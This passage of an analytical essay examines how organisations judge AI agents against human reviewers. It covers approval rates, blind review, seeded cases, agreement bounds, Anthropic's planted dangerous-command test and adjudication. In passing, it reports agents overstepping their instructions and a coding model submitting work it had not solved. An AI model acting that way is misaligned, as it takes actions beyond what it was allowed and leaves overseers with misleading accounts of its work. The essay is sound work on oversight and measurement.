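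Anthropic thinks most of the requests are probably for safe, routine commands, but such a high approval rate also suggests to it that many users click without reading. The reason to suspect habit is that a developer may face dozens or hundreds of these requests a day, often in the middle of other work. Parasuraman and Manzey's review would predict complacency in those conditions.

Most requests also appear to be harmless. Anthropic ran an automatic check on 10,000 real actions that Claude Code took for Anthropic employees, and the full check blocked only 0.4% of them, all of which Anthropic counts as false alarms. But the check missed 17% of a separate set of 52 actions in which the agent had overstepped its instructions, and employees may use Claude Code differently from customers. Still, if very few requests deserve a refusal, even a reviewer who reads every one will approve nearly all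 of them.

The approval rate can't distinguish careful reviewers from careless ones because it counts refusals without showing which requests they refused. If 30 of 1,000 requests deserve refusal, a careful developer refuses exactly those 30. A careless one also refuses 30, but for reasons unrelated to risk, such as a request interrupting her typing. Both have an approval rate of 97%, but the careless developer stops, on average, only about one of the 30 harmful requests.

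The 39% rejection rate for plans shows that users don't approve everything the agent proposes. It is weaker evidence that they neglect permission requests for commands, because even perfectly attentive users would probably reject more plans than commands. A plan leaves more room for taste, and a user may reject a sound one to add a requirement.

Users' settings also make the figures harder to interpret. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets some commands run without a request, and 25% of interactive sessions began with permission requests switched off. If people write rules for the commands they trust, the remaining requests should be riskier than average, which makes the 97% figure look more worrying. But the people most inclined to approve everything may have switched requests off, which would leave a more careful group in the count.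 The rise from 93% to 97% could therefore reflect a better agent, more tired users or a change in which requests still reach a person.

Anthropic published these figures to support a feature that replaces most permission requests with an automatic check, and it doesn't give the counts behind the approval rates. Testing whether people read the requests requires using requests whose danger is known in advance. Anthropic did this in a separate experiment with 1,053 paid testers.

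### Blind review of a random sample

In *blind review*, the reviewer decides before she sees the agent's answer. This is the most direct fix, because she can't be anchored by a proposal she hasn't seen or approve it without judging the case herself. The retailer doesn't need to do this for every case. Its software could pick incoming requests at random, hide the proposal until the employee has saved her decision, and leave the rest of the queue unchanged.

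Suppose the retailer handles 1,000 small refunds a month and sends 200 of them to blind review. Staff approve 96% of the 800 proposals that they can see, but their blind decisions match the agent's on only 86% of the sample. Because chance determined which requests went where, the ten-point gap mostly reflects what happens when staff see the proposal, apart from random variation. Some of that gap is legitimate tolerance for defensible answers. So the retailer should also ask a second employee to decide some of the sampled requests blind. If two employees match each other on 88%, the agent is almost as close to them as they are to one another. If they match on 97%, the agent has a problem that its approval rate was hiding. (Some blind matches also happen by luck, particularly when most requests deserve the same answer.)

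If a blind decision takes four minutes and an approval takes one, the sample adds ten hours of work a month. A second opinion on 100 of the requests adds nearly seven more hours. Account closures take longer to judge, but at 30 a month the retailer could review all of them blind. The method is impractical for some work at any volume. To judge a code change blind, a developer would have to write the change herself, and a mismatch with the agent's version would show little because there are many good ways to write it.

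The reviewer and the agent must each reach a decision before seeing the other's. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, gave 70 doctors written cases to diagnose with help from a specially instructed version of GPT-4. Some doctors saw the model's analysis first. Others wrote down their own diagnoses and passed them to the model, which had been instructed to analyse the case independently. In 58 of the cases, which the researchers examined later, the model's list included all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses 3% of the time when the model had gone first and 48% of the time when it had received the doctor's answers. Language models, like people, can anchor on an answer they have seen, so an agent that can read an employee's notes on a refund may just repeat her view.

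The same trial gives little reason to expect blind review to improve the decisions themselves. Doctors scored 85% when the model gave its analysis first and 82% when they began alone and saw it afterwards. The difference was not statistically significant, though the trial could detect only gaps of about ten points. The doctors who began alone had scored 75% before they saw the model's analysis. On final diagnoses and next steps, reading it raised their score in 36% of cases and lowered it in 8%. The retailer may therefore want to show its employee the proposal after her blind decision and let her change her mind before any money moves.

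If a reviewer answers once before seeing the agent's answer and again afterwards, both of her answers should be kept. *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis*, a review, recommends recording the clinician's initial decision, the AI's result and the final decision, then looking for changes from right to wrong as well as from wrong to right. When the agreement rate is used to decide whether to give the agent more autonomy, it should be calculated from the reviewer's initial decision, while the customer should get her final one.

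### Seeded cases

A *seeded case* is a case with a known right answer that the organisation places in the review queue to test its reviewers. The retailer might include a proposal to refund a parcel that the courier's records prove was delivered, and see whether anyone objects. Weber and Taneja recommend periodic seeded checks and monitoring of reviewers' engagement. But none of the conditions in their promotion rule depends on that engagement, so an agent could satisfy the rule even if its reviewer had failed every check.

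Results from seeded cases can also help adjust the agent's approval record for errors that reviewers miss. If staff correct 4% of the agent's proposals and catch 12 of 20 seeded errors (60%), the agent's true error rate may be nearer 6.7% (4% ÷ 0.6). This estimate assumes that every correction was justified and that the seeded errors were about as hard to spot as the agent's own.

The assumption about difficulty greatly affects the estimated error rate. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people to check figures that an AI had supposedly copied from tables of greenhouse gas emissions in company reports. The researchers had in fact chosen the figures and planted several kinds of error. Participants caught 82% of the errors that resembled typing mistakes, such as two confused digits, but only 31% of those that required understanding the rules about which figures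 counted. If reviewers correct 4% of proposals, a catch rate of 82% implies that about 5% of proposals are wrong, while a catch rate of 31% implies about 13%. A retailer that seeds its queue with obvious errors will therefore overestimate both its reviewers and its agent, so it should copy mistakes that the agent has actually made.

The seeded test cases should include correct proposals that look odd at first. Without them, a reviewer who rejects anything unusual would get a perfect score, and *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* shows how often people reject good advice. The system must also prevent an approved test refund from triggering a payment. Someone who knows the work well needs to spend time writing realistic cases. Staff who discover them may start looking for tests instead of mistakes, or resent being tricked, so it seems better to tell them in advance that the queue contains test cases,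 without saying which.

### Review times and the effort of correcting

Most review software can log how long each decision took, so time is the easiest check to run. It can reveal approvals made too quickly for anyone to have read the case, such as a three-page order history cleared in two seconds. It is much less useful for judging the other approvals. Beck and colleagues found almost no correlation between the time people spent and their accuracy. When they divided participants into four groups by time and controlled for other differences, slower participants were more accurate and missed fewer errors, but they also "corrected" more figures that were right. Schroeder's participants spent longer when they had suggestions, yet their answers still moved towards the model's. Reviewers could also meet a minimum review time just by waiting.

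The effort of making a correction also affects the record. Beck and colleagues let some participants just mark a figure as wrong, while others also had to enter the right one. Those with the extra step made fewer corrections and accepted more of the planted errors. They also rejected fewer correct figures, so their overall accuracy was no worse (68% against 66%, a difference that disappeared in the fuller analysis). But the drop in corrections matters for a promotion rule based on them. If the retailer adds a compulsory "reason for rejection" box to its refund screen, the agent's correction rate may fall even though its proposals are no better. Staff could instead reject with one click and explain a sample of their rejections later, though this would provide less detail for improving the agent.

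Bonuses seem an unreliable remedy. Beck and colleagues offered half of their participants an extra £0.75 for finishing among the most accurate tenth, and it made no meaningful difference, though a larger or more likely reward might have. Attitudes to AI mattered more. Sceptical participants caught more errors and were more accurate overall, though they also rejected more correct figures. Jarmak argues that a record built by one reviewer measures the reviewer and the agent together. If the retailer replaces a sceptical employee on the refund queue with an enthusiast, the agent's approval rate can rise past the threshold without any change in the agent.

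## When the reviewers are wrong

Blind review can show that the retailer's employee made up her own mind about a refund, but not that she was right. She may misread an order history, believe a customer who is lying or apply last year's returns policy. When she is wrong, the agreement rate goes up if the agent makes the same mistake and down if it gets the case right.

How much this matters depends on how often reviewers are wrong, which few organisations have measured. Even a rough estimate helps, because the reviewers' accuracy and the agreement rate together set limits on the agent's accuracy.

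### What an agreement rate implies about accuracy

If a decision has only two possible answers, such as refund or refuse, the employee and the agent are either both right or both wrong when they agree. When they disagree, exactly one of them is right, but the agreement rate doesn't show which.

Suppose the employee decides 1,000 requests and gets 900 right, and the agent disagrees with her on 50. If she is right in all 50 disagreements, the agent gets 50 fewer right than she does, or 850. If the agent is right in all 50, it gets 950 right. So with a reviewer who is 90% accurate and an agreement rate of 95%, the agent's accuracy is between 85% and 95%.

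For the general case, let h be the reviewer's accuracy, A the agreement rate, and r the share of all cases in which the two disagree and the reviewer is right. The agent loses r compared with the reviewer and gains the remaining disagreements, (1 − A) − r. Therefore

agent's accuracy = h + (1 − A) − 2r

The agent does best when r is as small as possible. That is zero if h is no larger than A. If h is larger than A, some of the reviewer's right answers must fall among the disagreements, so r is at least h − A. The agent does worst when r is as large as it can be, which is 1 − A or h, whichever is smaller. Putting these values into the equation gives

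|h − (1 − A)| ≤ agent's accuracy ≤ 1 − |A − h|

where the vertical bars mean the size of the difference, ignoring its sign. If there are more than two possible answers, both parties can be wrong in different ways, but the limits stay the same as long as h and A add up to at least 100%.

In practice the lower limit is the replacement bound again, stated as accuracy instead of error. The upper limit is less familiar. For a reviewer who is right 90% of the time, the range looks like this:

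| Agreement rate | Lowest possible accuracy of the agent | Highest possible accuracy of the agent |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 70% | 90% |
| 85% | 75% | 95% |
| 90% | 80% | 100% |
| 95% | 85% | 95% |
| 98% | 88% | 92% |
| 100% | 90% | 90% |

As agreement rises from 90% to 98%, the agent's lowest possible accuracy rises from 80% to 88%, but its highest possible accuracy falls from 100% to 92%. An agent that always agrees with the employee is exactly as accurate as she is.

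People often read an agent's rate of agreement with human reviewers as its accuracy. *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (Xu, Walder and Xu, 2021) proves that the agreement rate is a safe lower limit on accuracy if, on the items that people got wrong, the model is more likely to give the right answer than any particular wrong one. To meet this condition on a yes-or-no decision, the agent must be right on more than half of the items the reviewer got wrong.

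Suppose an employee makes 100 mistakes in reviewing 1,000 requests. If the agent disagrees with her on only 40 requests, it avoided at most 40 of those mistakes and repeated at least 60. Its agreement rate is 96%, but its accuracy is at most 94%. When reviewers are 90% accurate, any agreement rate above 95% overstates the agent's accuracy.

### The perfect agent and the copying agent

Suppose the retailer requires 95% agreement for promotion. An agent that decided every request correctly would match the employee only on the 900 she got right, so it would score 90% and fail. An agent that copied all her decisions, including the 100 mistakes, would score 100% and pass.

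Like the perfect agent, any agent that is more than 95% accurate has a true agreement rate below 95% with this employee, although it might reach the threshold by luck in a small sample. If engineers fix a mistake that the agent shared with the staff, its agreement rate falls, and a scheme with automatic demotion could send the improved version back to closer review. In a design like Weber and Taneja's, which reuses past corrections, a mistaken correction may even teach the agent to repeat the reviewer's mistake.

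A perfect agent scores better on approval rates than in blind review, because an employee who sees a right answer may recognise that it is better than her own. Blind review prevents anchoring by hiding the agent's answer, but it also removes this chance for employees to correct themselves. A retailer that introduces blind review should therefore check who was right in a sample of the disagreements before it fails an agent for disagreeing too often.

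An agent is unlikely to copy every mistake. Some are slips, such as clicking the wrong button at the end of a shift, and follow no pattern an agent could learn. Xu and colleagues cite research from 1970 in which a statistical model built to mimic experts' predictions was more accurate than the experts. The worrying errors are those reviewers make consistently, because an agent that learns their habits will learn these too.

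According to IEEE Spectrum's *Untold History of AI*, Geoffrey Franglen, vice-dean of St George's Hospital Medical School in London, studied how he and his colleagues screened written applications and wrote a program to imitate them. In 1979 the school ran the program alongside the human assessors, and it agreed with them 90 to 95% of the time. Administrators took this as proof that it could replace the assessors. By 1982 the program was doing all the initial screening, which eliminated about three-quarters of applicants.

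Two lecturers reported the program to the Commission for Racial Equality in 1986. The commission found that it used names and places of birth to classify applicants as Caucasian or non-Caucasian. A non-European name could take 15 points off an applicant's score, and women lost three points on average. In *A blot on the profession*, a 1988 editorial in the British Medical Journal, Lowry and Macpherson wrote that the program had added no bias of its own and was "merely reflecting that already in the system". By their account, as many as 60 of about 2,000 applicants a year may have missed an interview because of their sex or race.

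The editorial calls the 90 to 95% figure a correlation with the assessors' gradings, which is different from the percentage of decisions that matched. Either way, the school was measuring how closely the program agreed with its assessors, so the test could not have exposed a prejudice that the assessors shared.

### Anthropic's test with dangerous commands

In most review queues, nobody knows how accurate the reviewers are. In an experiment it published in August 2026, Anthropic avoided this problem by planting permission requests that should always be refused. A research vendor recruited 1,053 professional testers, who used Claude Code in a specially built test environment and approved or refused its requests. The testers knew only that they were being evaluated in a coding study, not which behaviour the researchers were measuring.

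Partway through each session, the text of one request changed to a clearly dangerous command. Nothing dangerous ran even if the tester approved it. Anthropic also put the same commands through the automated check that replaces most permission requests in Claude Code's auto mode.

The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%, and the check blocked 937, or 89%. Anthropic adds that the check blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, while testers blocked only 6 that the check allowed. The other two cells of the table follow by subtraction:

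| | Check blocked it | Check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The check and the testers made the same decision on 137 + 110 = 247 commands, an agreement rate of 23.5%. A company that judged the check by this figure would have rejected it. The testers allowed 910 commands, or 86.4%, so a useless check that allowed everything would have agreed with them at that rate. An agent that proposed the full set of commands would have had the same approval rate.

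The accuracy range holds here too. With h at 13.6% and A at 23.5%, the check's accuracy on these commands must be between 63% and 90%. It was 89%, near the top, because the tester was right in only 6 of the 806 disagreements.

The testers also did worse as sessions went on. They blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests, while the check's block rate stayed flat. By that point the testers were approving about 95% of the dangerous commands, which is roughly the acceptance rate the Cloud Security Alliance requires for promotion.

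These results warrant caution. Anthropic sells the product and published the study to support making auto mode the default. The testers were not working on their own projects, and a developer whose own database was at risk might have read more carefully. Anthropic doesn't say how many different commands it used. If it used only a few, the check faced far fewer than 1,053 separate problems, even though the experiment tested many people. Anthropic also doesn't say whether it randomly assigned how late the command appeared, so the testers in the longest sessions may have differed from the rest in other ways.

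All of the planted commands were dangerous, so a check that blocked everything would have scored 100%. In ordinary work, where most commands are harmless, people and the check would both allow nearly everything and agree far more often than 23.5% of the time. The check only allows or blocks what Claude Code proposes, so its score doesn't measure how well the agent would act without supervision. Both the testers and the check let 110 of the dangerous commands through.

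Anthropic's data from real use point the same way, though less clearly. Among sessions that its safety systems flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But a language model graded the harm, and developers generally choose their own mode, so those who kept manual approval may have been doing riskier work. Working developers may not catch dangerous commands at the same rate as the testers, who caught one in seven, but that result is poor enough that nobody should treat an approval of this kind as a correct answer without independent evidence that people read the requests.

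### How far reviewers agree with one another

Planted cases are harder to write for refunds, but the retailer can easily compare different employees' decisions on the same request. If two employees decide differently and the request has one right answer, at least one of them is wrong. Such disagreements also limit how often any agent can agree with the employees.

The machine-learning conference NeurIPS measured this kind of disagreement on a large scale in 2014 and again in 2021, by sending about a tenth of its submissions to two independent committees. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) revisited the 2014 results, and *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reported those from 2021.

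| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers with two committees | 166 | 882 |
| Both committees accepted | 22 | 99 |
| Only one committee accepted | 43 | 203 |
| Neither committee accepted | 101 | 580 |
| Disagreement between committees | 25.9% | 23.0% |
| Accepted papers that the other committee turned down | 49.4% | 50.6% |

About half of the list of accepted papers would have changed if the conference had run its review again with different people. The 2021 figure for disagreement is, if anything, too low, because it counts as agreements 118 papers that their authors withdrew after seeing the first reviews, before either committee had made a decision. Huang (2026), in *The Review Lottery*, excludes these papers and gets 26.6%. However, some authors answered only the more favourable set of reviews, which may have increased disagreement between the two committees.

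Now imagine an agent that decides the same 882 papers. It gives one answer per paper, so wherever the committees split, it matches one of them and contradicts the other. Its average agreement with the two committees therefore can't exceed

1 − (disagreement between the reviewers ÷ 2)

which is 88.5% on the 2021 figures. The agent could match one committee perfectly, but it would then match the other on only 77%. Nothing it could do would bring the average to 95%.

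The same ceiling applies to refunds. If two employees decide 88% of requests the same way, an agent can average at most 94% agreement with them. It can't meet a 95% threshold unless the employees agree on at least 90% of requests. The retailer should measure how often they agree before it sets the threshold, or it may spend months trying to improve an agent that had no chance of passing.

How often reviewers agree also limits how accurate they can be. Xu and colleagues prove a result which implies that two equally accurate reviewers can each be right no more often than the square root of their agreement rate. If two such employees agree on 81% of requests, each is right on at most 90%, because 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. The proof assumes that when one reviewer is right, the other is at least as likely as usual to be right, which is reasonable if some cases are easier than others. The retailer can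 therefore set an upper limit on h without an answer key. It can't set a lower limit this way, because employees who learned the same wrong rule may agree on everything.

Reviewers can disagree without either being wrong. Beygelzimer and colleagues asked the people in charge of the split papers why the two committees' decisions had differed. In 48% of responses, they called the paper a borderline case with no real disagreement. In 45% they stood by their own committee, and in only 7% they thought the other committee had been right. But some splits arose because one committee noticed an incorrect proof or very similar earlier work that the other missed. Cortes and Lawrence estimate that, after adjusting for harsh and lenient reviewers, about half of the variation in scores came from opinions particular to one reviewer.

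The ceiling is the same whether reviewers differ in taste or make mistakes, but the remedies are different. If employees disagree about scratched lamps because nobody has told them how generous to be, the retailer should set a policy, which will make both the staff and the agent more consistent. A clearer policy won't help much if they disagree because some of them misread courier records.

The rate at which human reviewers agree with each other is a fairer target than 95%, and Calderon and colleagues' test is based on it. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) draws its own benchmark from reviews of 26,731 submissions to 46 conferences.

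But an agent can reach the human rate without any judgement. In 2021, two NeurIPS committees reviewed the same papers and rejected most of them. An agent that rejected every paper would have agreed with the committees on 77.3% of papers on average, slightly more than the 77.0% on which they agreed with each other. It would have agreed with each committee on none of the papers that committee accepted, whereas the other committee agreed on about half of them. The retailer should therefore compute agreement separately for the requests that staff granted and the ones they refused.

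Another remedy is to compare the agent with the majority vote of three employees. If each employee is right 90% of the time and their mistakes are independent, the majority is right 97.2% of the time, so a perfect agent would score 97.2% and pass a 95% threshold. This requires three human decisions per case, so it is only practical for a sample of cases, and it doesn't correct mistakes that all three employees tend to make.

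Language models could serve as a cheaper panel. *APRES* (2026) found that committees of language models disagreed with one another about conference papers less than human committees do, particularly when the models came from the same family. Using them would raise the maximum possible agreement, but related models may also share mistakes. Cortes and Lawrence point out that committees that accepted papers based on their number of references would be perfectly consistent and still wrong.

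### When familiar errors are preferable

An organisation might accept all this and still prefer the copying agent, because it already has ways of handling the mistakes its staff make. The retailer's complaints staff can recognise a wrongly refused refund, its budget allows for some undeserved refunds, and a manager can explain both kinds of mistake to an auditor. A more accurate agent would make fewer mistakes, but some could be of kinds that nobody has prepared for.

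The agreement rate suits this more modest aim because it puts an upper limit on new mistakes. A mistake is new if the agent is wrong on a case that the employee would have got right, which requires the two to disagree. At 98% agreement, the agent can make at most 20 new mistakes in 1,000 decisions. The rate is therefore a better guide to whether the agent will make errors that the employee would not have made than to how many errors it will make in total.

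Suppose the staff make 100 mistakes in 1,000 refunds, at an average cost of £10, for a total of £1,000. A rival agent makes only 30, all of them unfamiliar. The agent's mistakes cost less in total if they average less than about £33 each. If the retailer doesn't know whether they would, it is reasonable to keep using staff, whose mistakes have a known cost, until a trial provides better figures. The case for preferring familiar errors is strongest when the organisation has measured them, can afford them and gives the people affected an easy way to have them corrected. Small refunds can meet all these conditions, since a customer refused £20 can write back and ask for a second look.

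The errors at St George's were familiar only to the school. The school even had a better record than most London medical schools. Lowry and Macpherson report that 12% of its students had non-European names, compared with 5% at Westminster. But the errors harmed rejected applicants, who had no say in the matter and no way of knowing why they had failed. The school couldn't defend its program by showing that its staff had been equally unfair.

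Copying a reviewer's mistakes can also make them more harmful to the people being assessed. Human reviewers vary, so an applicant whom one would mark down might be assessed by another who wouldn't, whereas a program applies the same penalty every time. Cortes and Lawrence argue that, if some errors are inevitable, variation may be good because it can prevent one type of paper from consistently losing out. Two processes with the same error rate can therefore treat a particular group of people very differently.

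Some organisations have a separate reason to prefer human errors, since a person who approves an action can be held accountable for it. Anthropic still recommends that people review the agent's actions themselves when they involve high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the systems that customers depend on. Its own testers caught fewer than one in seven dangerous commands, so having a named reviewer does not automatically make an action safer. The advice makes most sense if such changes are rare enough for an engineer to read each one properly. If she has to approve fifty requests in a morning, her review will do little to prevent a disaster, even though the company can hold her responsible for one.

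## Finding out who is right when agent and reviewer disagree

When the refund agent and an employee reach different decisions, the retailer needs *adjudication* to find out who was right. This means settling the case by a further, more careful judgement or by its known outcome. The adjudicated answer is the *reference standard*, the best available determination of the right decision, and the retailer can score both the agent and the employee against it.

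The retailer can learn whether the agent or the reviewer is more accurate by adjudicating only the refunds on which they disagree. Adjudicating every refund would take longer than the review the retailer hopes to avoid.

### Why agreements cancel

Suppose staff decide 1,000 refund requests blind, and the agent gives the same answer on 950. Since the two are right or wrong together on those 950, the cases drop out when one subtracts one score from the other, and only the other 50 count. Let b be the number of disagreements in which the agent is right, c the number in which the employee is right, and n the number of cases. Then

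agent's accuracy − reviewer's accuracy = (b − c) ÷ n

If the adjudicators side with the agent in 30 disagreements and with the employee in 20, the agent is ahead by 10 cases in 1,000, or one percentage point. (Where half refunds are possible, both can be wrong in different ways. Those cases cancel too.)

A lead this small could easily be luck, so the retailer can't yet claim that its agent is better than its staff. If the two were equally accurate, each disagreement would be like a fair coin toss, and 50 tosses split 30 to 20 or more unevenly, in either direction, about 20% of the time. This calculation is the exact form of McNemar's test, and it gives a p-value of 0.20. To meet the usual standard of 0.05, the agent would have needed a split of 33 to 17. If the agent were right in the same 60% of a larger set of disagreements, the result would narrowly miss that standard with 100 disagreements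 (p = 0.057) but meet it with 150 (p = 0.02). At this rate of disagreement, finding 150 would take 3,000 blind reviews.

Comparing the agent and the reviewer on the same requests still leaves less uncertainty than comparing their totals on separate batches, because hard cases affect both scores. Jarmak makes this point about software systems. Some results are clear, such as those of Anthropic's experiment with planted commands, where the disagreements split 800 to 6 in favour of the automated check.

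In *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* (2026), a person and a language model each labelled 60 records with the permissions an AI agent should have, and they differed on 20. A review attributed 10 of the differences to the person's mistakes and 8 to the model's, and set aside 2 as ambiguous. Treating the person's labels as correct would have counted all 20 as the model's mistakes. But when the researchers adjudicated 24 disagreements about how sensitive the records were, the person was right in 17 and the model in 6. By the exact test, the 10 to 8 split is no evidence of a difference in accuracy, while 17 to 6 gives a p-value of about 0.03. A model can match a person on one kind of decision and do worse on another, so the retailer should adjudicate each action category separately.

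### Errors that agent and reviewer share

The 950 agreements largely determine how high the two scores are, but they don't affect the gap between them. The table shows how the scores change with the number of agreed answers that were wrong.

| Shared errors in 950 agreements | Employee's accuracy | Agent's accuracy | Agent's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 97% | 98% | 1 point |
| 40 | 93% | 94% | 1 point |
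| 190 | 78% | 79% | 1 point |

The retailer might promote the agent in the first two rows. In the last row, it has a serious problem with its refunds that adjudicating all 50 disagreements would not reveal, so it also has to adjudicate some of the agreed cases. If it adjudicates 95 of these 950 cases at random and finds 4 wrong, it can estimate that about 40 of the 950 are shared errors. This also lets it estimate the reviewers' accuracy, which it needs for the accuracy range in the previous section.

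The sample has to be random. If the retailer picks agreed cases that look suspicious, it will probably find more errors, but it can't use their error rate to estimate the rate among all agreed cases. *AI Identity Disclosure Under Professional Personas* (2025) acknowledges this problem in its own check of an automated grader. The grader's output partly determined which answers people checked, so the error rates from that check are not estimates for the whole set.

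Medical researchers call the practice of skipping the agreed cases *discrepant analysis*. As *The cost of not having a perfect reference in diagnostic accuracy studies* (2016) describes it, they compare a new test with an imperfect older one, assume that both are correct wherever they agree, and use a third test to settle the rest. In the refund example, this method produces the first row of the table no matter how many errors the agent and reviewer share. If they shared 40 errors, it would overstate the accuracy of both by four percentage points.

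Correcting only the disputed answers can still be useful, as long as nobody treats the result as the true accuracy. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026), which compares an automated grader with GPT-6, replaces the supplied answers with a human adjudicator's only on the adjudicated items, and calls the result "a sensitivity analysis, not a new accuracy". On the disputed items, the adjudicator's answers favoured GPT-6 more than the supplied answers did, by 1.7 points of accuracy in one comparison and 3.3 in another. Both differences are larger than the refund agent's lead, so the choice of adjudicator can decide who scores higher.

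### Ways to settle a case

A panel of senior staff is the most general method. The panel must not know which answer came from the agent, since a manager who wants the project to succeed may favour the agent's answer, and a colleague may side with the employee. If the choice is only between refunding and refusing, the panel can decide from the file without seeing either answer. If it has to choose between two amounts or two written replies, the retailer should remove the names and shuffle the order. *JEV-as-a-Judge* used a similar protocol, fixed before anyone judged an item, which gave each item a meaningless identifier, swapped the order of the answers by a mechanical rule and hid the existing labels.

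The retailer should also mix the agreed cases with the disputed ones so the panel can't tell which are which. At ten minutes each, the 50 disputed cases and 95 agreed ones would take one senior person about 24 hours to review.

Many research teams use a third opinion as a tie-breaker instead. In *Do AI Scientists Know What's New?* (2026), two people judged 100 claims that earlier work had anticipated a research paper. A third person, who couldn't see their labels, judged the 63 on which the first two differed in any respect, and the majority view became final. This kind of vote cannot overturn an answer that the first two people share. In the refund audit, the panel's decision should replace the earlier answers rather than count as one more vote.

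Experts can be wrong too. In *Beyond Majority Vote* (2026), a study of errors in medical text, the first reviewers mostly agreed that a passage contained no error, while the medical experts and fact checkers who adjudicated mostly agreed that it did. The groups judged different subsets of the passages, so the contrast doesn't show how often the first reviewers were wrong, but it is a reason to doubt that their agreement settles a case. Some passages went to two adjudicators because experts sometimes disagree, and the retailer could do the same. If two senior managers often split on the same disputed refunds, a result of 30 to 20 is even less certain than the p-value indicates. Official answers can also be wrong. *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams* (2026) re-examined 74 disputed cases and dropped 3 because the exam's official answer contradicted current medical knowledge.

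A mechanical check avoids opinion altogether. The bank's records show whether a card was charged twice, and the courier's records usually show whether a parcel arrived. For software, a team can run the code. Jarmak reports a set of trials in which one coding model submitted work every time, but an external check found that it had solved only 44% of the tasks. These checks take so little effort that a team can run them on every case, agreed or disputed, but they can't settle questions that no record covers, such as how generous the retailer should be about a scratched lamp.

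The retailer could also wait to see how each case turns out. This works well when the outcome depends mainly on the decision, as when an agent restarts a server and the server either recovers or doesn't. It works less well when luck or hidden facts affect the result. *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026), a paper on measuring the quality of decisions, points out that a sound decision can have a bad outcome. An employee who refunds a customer with a spotless record has decided well, even if the customer later proves to be a thief. Over hundreds of cases, much of this luck evens out, but some outcomes will still be missing because the decision itself made them impossible to observe.

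### Outcomes that nobody observes

A bank that refuses a loan never learns whether the applicant would have repaid it. Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues named this the *selective labels problem* in *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017). The "labels" are the known outcomes, and they are selective because earlier human decisions determined which outcomes anyone could see. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026), a study of heart-trace software, links the problem to medical work in 1983 on *verification bias*, which arises when only some patients receive the definitive test. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) lists further examples from hiring, child welfare, financial auditing and content moderation.

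The missing outcomes all come from one kind of disagreement. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, recalls advising a company that made very small loans. When a loan officer had approved a loan that the model would have refused, the repayment records showed who was right. When the officer had refused a loan that the model would have approved, there was no repayment to check, so outcomes could not show whether the model was right to be more generous than the staff.

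*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analyses a trial in a Wisconsin court that had this problem. A risk score was used to recommend whether to require cash bail from people who had just been arrested, and the judge saw the recommendation only in randomly chosen cases. In 943 cases the judge decided without it, which amounts to blind review.

| | Score would release without cash bail | Score would require cash bail |
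|---|---|---|
| Judge released without cash bail | 510 | 195 |
| Judge required cash bail | 89 | 149 |

The judge and the score disagreed on 284 cases. Court records show which of the 195 people the judge released against the score's recommendation later missed a hearing or committed a new crime. The judge imposed bail on the other 89 against the recommendation, and nobody knows how they would have behaved without it. Either the judge or the score could have been right about each of those 89, so the gap in accuracy is uncertain by 9.4 points in either direction.

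The comparison can still give a clear result. If fewer than 53 of the 195 had misbehaved, the score would have been less accurate than the judge even if it was right about all 89 others. Ben-Michael and colleagues used the other half of the trial and facts about each person to narrow the range further. They found that following the score alone would have led to more unnecessary cash bail than the judge's decisions did. When they counted only new violent crimes as misconduct, the score's overall error rate was also significantly higher than the judge's. Llama 3, a language model from 2024, was also harsher and less accurate than the judge. These are interim results from one county, and a newer model might do better.

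The same paper has a cautious rule that replaces the human with the machine only in types of case where the machine would make fewer or less serious errors even if every missing outcome counted against it. In the bail data, with any new crime as the outcome, the rule followed the score only for people with many risk factors and improved the worst-case error rate by just 0.4 percentage points. A retailer that used this rule would give its agent autonomy in few categories at first, but would not rely on guesses about outcomes it had never seen.

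Other methods get more from the same records by making assumptions. Lakkaraju and colleagues proposed *contraction*, which relies on some people being more lenient than others. Suppose requests are assigned to employees at random, and one employee grants 900 of her 1,000 requests while a stricter colleague grants 800 of his. The retailer takes the 900 that she granted and has the agent refuse the 100 it ranks as riskiest. The agent and the strict colleague have then each granted 800, and the retailer can compare how many of each 800 proved fraudulent. Contraction needs an agent that can rank requests by risk, and it can't test the agent on requests that the lenient employee refused. Kleinberg and colleagues also relied on differences between decision-makers in a 2018 study of human decisions and machine predictions.

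An analyst could instead assume that, among cases with the same recorded facts, the missing outcomes resemble the known ones. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (Liu, Molinari and Velez, 2026) shows that this assumption allows exact estimates of how far a decision rule must trade accuracy against fairness. The assumption fails if the employee refused a refund because of something the records omit, such as a caller who kept changing his story. Even without it, Liu and colleagues can sometimes construct a rule that is more accurate for two groups of people, and no less fair, whatever the missing outcomes would have been.

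When an outcome can never be known, expert opinion has to take its place. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) deals with predictions of neurological recovery, where doctors' treatment decisions can leave the outcome unknown. The researchers score a model against real outcomes where they have them and against experts' guesses elsewhere, keeping the two groups of cases separate. The retailer should also report the two results separately, because a panel's guess about a refused customer is weaker evidence than a bank record.

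The retailer can find out some of the missing outcomes more easily than a court or a hospital can. A judge, for example, can't release people at random to see who commits a crime. Suppose that in 22 of the 50 disagreements, the employee refused a £20 refund that the agent would have granted. The retailer could pay all 22 refunds for £440 and watch for signs of fraud. It could also wait a week or so before closing a few of the accounts that staff wanted to close.

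### Showing that the agent is not much worse

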